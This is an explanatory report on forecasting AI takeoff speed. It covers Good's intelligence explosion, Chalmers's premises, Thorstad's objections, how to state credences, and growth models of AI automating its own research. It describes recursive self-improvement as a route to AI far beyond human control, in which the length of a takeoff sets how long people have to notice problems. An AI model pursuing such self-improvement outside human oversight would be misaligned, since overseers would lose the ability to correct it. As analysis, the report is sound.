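# How Confident to Be About AI Takeoff: Certainty, Evidence and the Expression of Uncertainty

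## What does a forecast of AI takeoff claim?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that match human researchers to systems that far surpass them. Forecasters disagree about whether it would take weeks, years or decades, and some doubt it will happen at all. Its length matters because it determines how much time people would have to notice that something was going wrong and respond.

Most writers trace the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected that, until then, the best intellectual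 work would come from people and computers working closely together, much as they do in AI laboratories in 2026.

Researchers at AI companies look for better training methods, write code to try them and run experiments. When an AI system does part of this work, the company finds improvements sooner, its next system is more capable, and that system can take over a larger part. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI helping to build its successors, whether or not progress accelerates. An intelligence explosion is the stronger case, in which progress keeps speeding up because AI does the research.

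A company can run many copies of one AI system at once, which strengthens the loop. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from an AI policy research institute, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Other factors could slow the loop. Each new idea may take more work to find than the last, some tasks may be hard to automate, and experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is.

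Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, in which AI improves algorithms and data, from two hardware loops, in which AI designs better chips or helps manufacture more of them. A software-only explosion, with the stock of chips held fixed, would not be delayed by factory construction, so the shortest takeoff forecasts usually rely on one.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because parts of the loop are now running. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive had asked the industry in September to slow down. Observers still interpret such work differently.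 CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January, contrasts those who see the early stages of Good's loop with those who see ordinary tools, comparable to a spreadsheet replacing paper.

### Four claims that travel together

Someone who predicts "an AI takeoff in the early 2030s" is making at least four claims: that AI will be doing the work of AI researchers by then, that progress will speed up as a result, that it will speed up by a particular amount, and that it will go a long way before it levels off.

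Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability, and they vary greatly with the ability in question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, a change of wording can change the answers by ten to fifteen years. Neither the dates nor the 69-year gap between them is a forecast of takeoff speed, because both questions are about when machines will reach a level of ability, not how soon they will surpass it.

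Automating AI research would not necessarily accelerate AI progress. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence and found empirical support for the view that AI companies are moving rapidly towards fully automated research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to reach that point by 2028, and in a simple METR model, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Yet IFP also allowed that full automation might only keep capabilities growing on their present trend. If discoveries become harder to find as quickly as the automated workforce grows, the extra effort would only maintain the current pace. A shortage of training data could have a similar effect, and so could gains in checkable subjects such as mathematics if they fail to carry over to messier work.

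*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, says a software explosion depends on three conditions. Improvements must not get harder too quickly. There must be no ceiling just above human level. And research must be limited by a shortage of intelligence, not by a physical process that can't be sped up.

How fast AI progress goes and how far it goes are also separate questions. If progress ran at ten times its old rate for three months and then hit a limit, those months would produce two and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate. Progress at twice the old rate for a decade would produce 20 years' worth.

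A person can be confident of automation and quite unsure about what follows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2032. If that happens, she gives a 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate. If it does, she gives a 50 per cent chance that the acceleration will be tenfold, and if it is, a 50 per cent chance that it will last long enough to yield ten years' progress. Multiplying the four numbers gives a little under 14 per cent for all four happening. The figures are invented, but the pattern is close to IFP's position. Good was less confident about the first step than about what would follow. He thought it only "more probable than not" that anyone would build his machine in the twentieth century, but called the resulting explosion unquestionable.

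### Definitions of speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between roughly human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. People have since used the terms more loosely, and in this report "fast takeoff" means one lasting about a year or less, a range Bostrom would mostly have called moderate. Any such interval is hard to measure because its start and end are unclear. AI systems can be far ahead of people in one kind of work and behind in another, so two honest observers might place the start years apart.

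In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test for distinguishing slow takeoffs from fast ones. As described in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the best-known debate about the subject, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that grows 3 per cent a year needs about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history. The test is meant to distinguish whether AI that is merely very powerful will transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI arrives. Christiano expected a gap of years between the two.

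The test gives a definite answer where Bostrom's clock leaves room for argument, but that answer can depend on exactly which years are compared. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to the historical record. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and the 1,200 years up to 1300 had seen no doubling, which looks like a fast transition on a very long scale. But output had declined between 1100 and 1300, and the 1,200 years up to 1200 did contain a doubling. On a strict reading, the case therefore doesn't qualify as a fast transition.

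A third way to express speed is to count how many years of progress at the old rate fit into a shorter period. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which many years of progress fit into months, and GovAI uses nearly the same formulation. A forecast of this kind has to specify whose progress it counts, which year's pace is the baseline, and what the progress is in. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts "a century in a decade", a tenfold rate, of progress in technology in general. That could happen without a tenfold rate of progress in AI itself, and vice versa.

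These measures can classify the same future differently. In one hypothetical case, world output grows by 19 per cent a year from 2030 to 2033, doubling over the four years, as AI systems below the level of human researchers spread through offices and factories. AI matches human researchers at the start of 2034 and is far beyond them ten months later, after ten years' worth of progress at the pace of the early 2020s. Output then doubles during 2035. This takeoff is fast if measured by calendar time with a cut-off of one year, but slow by Christiano's test, because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one.

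The reverse can also happen. Suppose AI takes six years to go from matching researchers to far surpassing them, with progress at twice the old rate, while regulators and cautious firms keep it out of the economy. Output grows at 3 per cent a year until the restrictions end, then doubles in a year.

| Measure | Ten-month takeoff, after a boom | Six-year takeoff, before a boom |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's classes | Moderate | Moderate |
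| Cut-off of about a year | Fast | Not fast |
| Progress at the old rate | Ten years in ten months | Twelve years in six years |
| Christiano's doublings | Slow | Fast |

Other starting points give different answers. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports his prediction that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. Much of the three years could pass before AI matches researchers, so his "three years" and somebody else's "ten months" may differ because they are measured from different starting points.

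### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

A takeoff can be continuous and still be over in months. The Davidson essay compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. A takeoff is discontinuous if capability, or its rate of growth, suddenly departs from what the earlier trend would have led people to expect.

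*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses older technologies to illustrate the difference between gradual and discontinuous progress. Guns were at first worse weapons than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions. Their progress sped up sharply during the industrial revolution, but without any single leap. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump, because a chain reaction does not occur until every piece is in place. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for a jump in AI, given the money now going into it. Anyone who expects a jump therefore needs a reason to think that AI resembles nuclear weapons, with a threshold below which self-improvement dies out and above which it sustains itself.

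The same essay redraws a diagram of Bostrom's, in which growth is steady until AI reaches the human level and then turns sharply upward. In the redrawn version, weaker AI speeds up research a little, and somewhat stronger AI speeds it up more. Both curves are about equally steep once AI is superhuman, but the redrawn curve reaches that point earlier because its acceleration starts sooner. A forecast of "gradual" takeoff can therefore go with shorter timelines, even though the word may sound reassuring.

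Well-known positions combine these answers in ways that a single scale from slow to fast can't represent. According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects both an intelligence explosion and a jump around the human level. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still thinks the economy could start doubling every few weeks or months.

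### How forecasters state their confidence

A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. Someone with that credence would not be astonished if a fast takeoff happened.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days when a weather forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single day's weather would show very little about calibration. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts daily, but Sarma and colleagues note that the study of advanced AI lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to calibrate anyone.

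For quantities such as the length of a takeoff, forecasters often give a probability interval, which is a range together with the chance that the true value lies inside it. Someone whose 80 per cent interval runs from four months to twelve years gives a one in five chance to a value outside that range, and has not ruled out either a fast or a slow takeoff. Measurements also come with ranges, which show how uncertain the central estimate is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around METR's twofold estimate.

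A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. The subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is an example: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Someone can accept that sentence and still think superintelligence within a year is unlikely, because they doubt that acceleration will compound or distrust naive extrapolation. Newspaper summaries tend to drop the "if", which makes the prediction much bolder.

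## Why can a claim about takeoff not be as certain as a theorem or a physical law?

Good wrote that if anyone built an ultraintelligent machine, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Most people reserve that word for claims as certain as those of arithmetic, or perhaps the law of gravity. Whether it suits a claim about takeoff depends on what kind of evidence or argument supports the claim.

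### From theorems to takeoffs

A theorem follows from axioms by steps that anyone can check. One example is the theorem that 53 is prime. If 53 had factors other than 1 and itself, one of them would be a prime no larger than the square root of 53, which is about 7.3. But dividing 53 by 2, 3, 5 or 7 leaves a remainder, so 53 is prime. No discovery about the world could overturn this. A person checking the proof can still make a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the odds of rare catastrophes, puts the chance of a mistake at roughly one in a thousand for each simple calculation, based partly on dosing errors in hospitals. Longer proofs leave more room for mistakes, though software that checks every line can make them very rare.

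A physical law is supported by predictions that could have failed, not by a proof. Astronomers have compared Newton's mechanics with the motions of the planets for more than three centuries, and engineers rely on it to launch spacecraft. Its predictions are wrong for electrons in atoms, but physicists know roughly where it stops being accurate. Ord and colleagues call a theory adequate if it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the job requires. Someone who uses Newton's laws inside their tested range can be extremely confident in the predictions without believing that the laws are exactly true.

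An empirical trend is a curve that fits past data, often without any deeper reason to expect it to continue. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held closely for fifty years. Twenty-five doublings between 1972 and 2022 would have turned 3,500 transistors into about 117 billion, and the best circuits of 2022 had 114 billion, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Yet Thorstad reports that most forecasters expect the trend to end this decade or think it already has. Extrapolation failed more badly for world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026.

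The scaling laws of AI are trends too. They describe how a model's error on a test, such as predicting the next word of a text, falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and computing power grow. Thorstad notes that even most researchers who study these curves are wary of projecting current growth forward. If the curve did hold, it would give only the error in predicting text, and a forecaster would still have to guess what that error implies for skill at research.

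Claims about takeoff have less support than any of these. Nobody has observed a completed takeoff, so there is no past case to fit a curve to. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed concerns the approach to a takeoff at most, and a forecaster has to extrapolate from there to systems far beyond any that researchers have studied. There is also no agreed measure of what is supposed to take off. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recent models often track computational efficiency instead, meaning how much AI labour a company gets from a given stock of chips. Such a model could be right about efficiency without showing how intelligent the systems become.

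### Good's argument as a proof

Good's argument looks like a deduction, and its first step is deductive. A machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity must also outdo them at designing machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity.

The next step is weaker. Being a better designer might mean producing the same designs faster or more cheaply, which would not guarantee a machine better than the designer itself. Even if it means producing better designs, Good's premises don't guarantee that each machine will build its successor, that the improvements will add up to something large, or that they will come quickly enough to count as an "explosion".

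Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, that machine manages an improvement of 5 per cent, the next manages 2.5 per cent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good imagined, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. This counterexample shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, although it might still be true.

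Good's argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human being, which is the end of a takeoff. Even if his argument had no flaws, we could not use it to work out how long AI would take to get from matching researchers to that level.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. It has three premises:

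1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. With these qualifications, the conclusion that there will be superintelligence follows from the premises.

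The timing in Chalmers's argument is looser than the word "singularity" suggests. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" was not unreasonable for the later steps. Someone could accept all three premises as he stated them and still expect a takeoff lasting several decades.

Chalmers based his argument for human-level AI partly on evolution. If a process without foresight produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too, and faster. For AI beyond the human level, he relied on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Copying a human brain more and more accurately would not be, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original.

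The step to superintelligence rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a system that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can produce one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than 100. If each gain is instead half the one before, even an infinite number of steps adds only about 21 per cent in total. Whether the process reaches superintelligence depends mostly on which of these patterns is closer to the truth, and for how many steps.

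Chalmers conceded that the thesis might fail, and named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that their design abilities differed by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

This is weak support for such an important premise. Thorstad objects that it is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that it can't show what would happen after dozens of rounds of self-improvement. He also objects to equating intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

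Chalmers also answered people who doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing. His argument needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. Relying on this link adds a new uncertainty, because AI could become extraordinarily good at programming while the abilities that matter elsewhere lag behind.

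A valid argument supports its conclusion no more strongly than its weakest premise allows, and usually somewhat less, because doubts about the premises combine. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.95 to human-level AI, 0.9 to AI beyond the human level if that happens, and 0.5 to superintelligence if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.43. Complete certainty about the first two would raise it only to 0.5. The rapid progress of AI since 2010 has made human-level AI look much more likely, but it can't raise the result above 0.5 unless it also bears on what happens after that.

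### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

Thorstad disputes the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks the claim's defenders bear the burden of proof and have not met it, though he doesn't think such growth is physically impossible.

His case starts from the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it deserves a low credence before anyone examines the arguments for it. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he adds that weak arguments should not move people far from that starting point. The rule is sound, but it doesn't settle how low to start. Sustained acceleration has happened before. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population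 and economic growth rates had both risen substantially over the last million years. But the projection that population would become infinite in 2026 is a precedent for doubting that such acceleration will continue. Forecasters who choose different precedents will start from different credences.

Thorstad also objects that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort. He argues that even a mild effect of this kind would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

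The best reply is that the research workforce compounds too. Suppose each doubling of AI efficiency takes 50 per cent more research than the last, but also doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third just under seven. After ten doublings, the next requires about 58 times as much research as the first, but the workforce is 1,024 times as large. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, progress would slow down.

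*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds diminishing returns into its model in this way and still produces an explosion when the returns to research exceed a threshold. Whether they do is an empirical question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the returns to software research may be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive. Thorstad's objection therefore does not rule out an explosion, but it does make one depend on the size of the returns to research, which nobody has measured well.

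He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This arithmetic does rule out unlimited acceleration, but research at ten times its old speed would fit a year's work into about five weeks, which is enough for many forecasts of a fast takeoff.

It is harder to estimate how much of the work resists being sped up. In AI research, the bottleneck may be the computing power that experiments require. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), its effect depends heavily on how easily a company can substitute labour for computing power. If substitution is hard, extra AI researchers soon contribute very little. A software explosion would then occur only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that a fixed number of human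 researchers could have caused the explosion without AI.

Thorstad also points to physical constraints on hardware, including transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, the heat that densely packed circuits produce, and factories that cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt a rapid explosion that relies on making more and better chips, but much weaker reasons to doubt a software explosion, which needs no new chips.

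His last objection is that intelligence does not rise in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, he observes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

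Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points while an opponent's rating stays fixed multiplies the expected odds of beating that opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, had already admitted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version on which it fails. The shape of a curve can't settle the dispute until both sides agree on what the vertical axis should measure.

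There are also many possibilities between the kind of takeoff Thorstad argues against and no takeoff at all. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophers' criticisms, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. That seems the fairest reading of the exchange, because Thorstad's objections are strong against growth over many orders of magnitude but much weaker against a year or two of very rapid progress.

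Some critics have gone much further than Thorstad. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares annual spending on AI research, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The paper treats this pattern as a refutation of the intelligence explosion. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. Models with diminishing returns also predict rising costs while people still do most of the research. The data are compatible with either an explosion or its absence, so "refuted" overstates the evidence as much as "unquestionably" did in 1965.

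### Why no credence should be exactly 0 or 1

Yudkowsky has argued that people should not be absolutely certain even of arithmetic. In *Infinite Certainty*, he distinguishes whether a statement is true from how confident anyone should be in it. Perhaps nothing has ever travelled faster than light and nothing ever will, but a physicist who believes this can still be slightly unsure of it. Similarly, a coin under someone's hand is definitely showing heads or tails, even though the person doesn't know which.

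*Infinite Certainty* tests extreme confidence by imagining many claims held with the same strength. Anyone who is 99.99 per cent sure of a claim should be able to make 10,000 independent claims of that quality with only about one error. It suggests that "2 + 2 = 4" might meet this standard but that "53 is a prime number" probably would not, because a person making thousands of similar assertions would make more than one mistake. Confidence of 99.9999 per cent would require a million claims, which would take about a year to say aloud. Few people could list even a hundred predictions about future technology and expect to get 99 of them right.

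*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* explains this using odds. A credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, 0.9999 is 9,999 to 1, and 1 would be infinity to 1. Updating on new evidence means multiplying the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from a credence of 0.7 to 0.9999 therefore takes evidence about 4,300 times more likely if the claim is true, and no finite amount of evidence can raise the credence to 1.

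The same rule applies to dismissals. A sceptic who gives a fast takeoff one chance in 10,000, then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely if one is coming than if it isn't, should move to about one chance in 100. A sceptic who started at exactly zero would stay there whatever the evidence, even while living through a fast takeoff, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

The proposal is awkward as mathematics, because standard probability theory gives a probability of 1 to the complete set of outcomes, and Yudkowsky accepts that some familiar theorems would need new derivations without this. It works better as advice about beliefs, and statisticians have long had a version of it, called Cromwell's rule. Under this advice, arithmetic still deserves a credence only very slightly below 1, while claims about takeoff deserve one well below 1.

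### Allowing for a flawed argument

How wide the gap should be depends partly on how likely the argument is to be wrong. Ord and colleagues start from the observation that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation itself is sound. If X is the event and A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A unsound) × P(A unsound)

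Suppose a model implies a 99 per cent chance that a fast takeoff will follow once AI matches human researchers. A forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the argument behind the model is sound, and would give a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance if it were not. The forecaster's overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. Raising the model's figure to 100 per cent would increase this by less than one percentage point, but learning whether the argument is sound would move it to either 99 or 30 per cent.

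Doubt about a sceptic's argument reduces confidence in its conclusion in the same way. If the argument implies a 1 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, and the other figures stay the same, the overall chance is 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or nearly 10 per cent. Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in very low estimates like this one, which doubt tends to raise, but they note that doubt also lowers very high estimates.

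An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the calculations, and there are historical examples of each. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the way it loses heat. His theory was wrong because physicists of his time did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 a spacecraft sent to Mars was lost through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

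An argument about takeoff could fail in any of these ways. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that economic theories of research apply to AI researchers, 80 per cent sure that, if they do, a particular model leaves out nothing important, and 97 per cent sure of the calculations. The chance that all three hold is then about 70 per cent. These figures are judgements, and the chance of a fast takeoff if the argument fails is even harder to judge. But a forecaster who ignores the case where the argument fails is in effect assuming that it can't be wrong.

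### What physics settles

Physics does rule out a takeoff in which computing speed becomes infinite. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which AI systems design faster processors and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. This can't happen, because there is a limit to how much computation is possible if current physics is right, or even if the supply of energy is merely finite. Ord interprets the infinities in such models as a sign that some missing factor must take over before the curve reaches them. He also proves that a model can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

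But ruling out infinite speed resolves very little of the disagreement among forecasters. Suppose some physical limit stops the speed explosion after ten doublings. Processors are by then 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the process has taken just under four years, almost exactly as long as the impossible version with infinitely many doublings. The limit prevents further doublings but doesn't slow the ten that people would live through.

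The laws of physics also don't show how capable AI could become in practice. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the greatest possible intelligence, which suggests that intelligence above the human level is possible but not how far above. A shortage of energy, money or new ideas could halt progress long before any law of nature did. A finite ceiling could be ten times or a billion times above the best human researchers, and AI could approach either one over a few months or over a century.

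## What do the mathematical models of takeoff prove, and what do they assume?

To estimate how quickly AI would approach such a ceiling, a forecaster needs a rule that relates AI's current ability to the speed of future research. Most recent modellers use one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why economic growth held roughly steady through the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

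### Jones's law of research

Jones's law gives the speed of technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. It reflects what economists call "stepping on toes", where people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and reflects "fishing out", where researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

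A fixed number of researchers therefore can't keep technology growing exponentially. The growth rate stays constant only if the rise in L^λ cancels the rise in A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 1.5 and the workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 6 per cent. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production*, r largely determines the long-run behaviour of any growth model that contains this law. During steady growth, cumulative research doubles as often as the workforce does, so r is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

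### Putting AI in the researchers' place

In a model of a software intelligence explosion, A stands for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability on the same chips. If C is the company's computing power and AI does all the research, then research labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's law gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

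Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With the stock of chips fixed, only A^(λ−β) changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. The condition for acceleration, λ > β, is the same as r > 1.

Papers use "r" for different quantities. Below, r means the returns to research, λ/β, or the equivalent in a larger model, while Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, the returns to research are 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

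Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a larger model in which research also needs computing power for experiments. They give labour an exponent α (alpha) for its share of the research input, so the condition for acceleration becomes λα > β and r becomes λα/β. Their central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which make r equal to 1.2. Without α, r would be 2.4. Including experiments therefore halves r, even though it adds no information about how quickly ideas get harder to find. They also make an assumption about how far plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power, and they acknowledge that this assumption is important.

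### Ten doublings

In the simpler model, each doubling of efficiency, A, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before.

| | λ − β = +0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
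| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take seven years longer in the last column than in the first, but the length of the second doubling differs by less than two months between those columns. Real measurements are too rough to detect a gap that small. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which includes the length of the second doubling in all three columns.

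By the fifth doubling the difference would be hard to miss. But in the accelerating case, nearly two years would have passed by then and the remaining five doublings would take less than a year, leaving little time to use the evidence once it became clear.

The value of r shows whether progress accelerates but not how sharply. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.15, r is also 2, but each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 20 months in the first case and 39 in the second.

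The value of r also doesn't settle whether a takeoff is fast, because the starting pace and the number of doublings needed matter as much as whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes just one month, because so many AI researchers are at work. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Conversely, if the first doubling in the table took five years instead of six months, ten doublings would take 29 years even in the accelerating case.

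### Reasons to doubt the formula

These results follow from the equation, as anyone can check, but the evidence that AI research fits the equation is much weaker. Erdil and colleagues consider Jones's law appropriate where exponential growth in research effort should eventually produce exponential growth in technology. Eth and Davidson argue that AI software fits this description, because its efficiency and the number of AI researchers have both grown roughly exponentially. They also point to transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But they concede that most of their evidence for the relationship is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake about it could turn their analysis "on its head". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and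 calls the existing models misspecified.

Another doubtful assumption is that λ and β stay the same however far the software improves. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r instead falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, a roughly billion-fold improvement. Then r falls by 0.04 per doubling, and progress stops accelerating after five doublings. If r stayed at 1.2 until the software was close to the ceiling, progress would accelerate almost all the way there. No data show which pattern is right, and Davidson and Houlden say their rule could be too aggressive or too conservative.

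A LessWrong reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that its model looked more rigorous than its justification warranted. Davidson and Houlden themselves call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast from the model, but a weaker reason to give up the equation, because someone who rejects the forecast can use the equation to say which exponent or assumption they reject.

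### Growth that never reaches infinity

When λ is larger than β, the doubling times in the simple model shrink so quickly that their total is finite. In the first column of the table, the total never exceeds three years and ten months, however many doublings there are. The curve therefore has a vertical asymptote, a date by which A has passed every finite level. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The 1960 model in which world population became infinite in 2026 had the same kind of curve.

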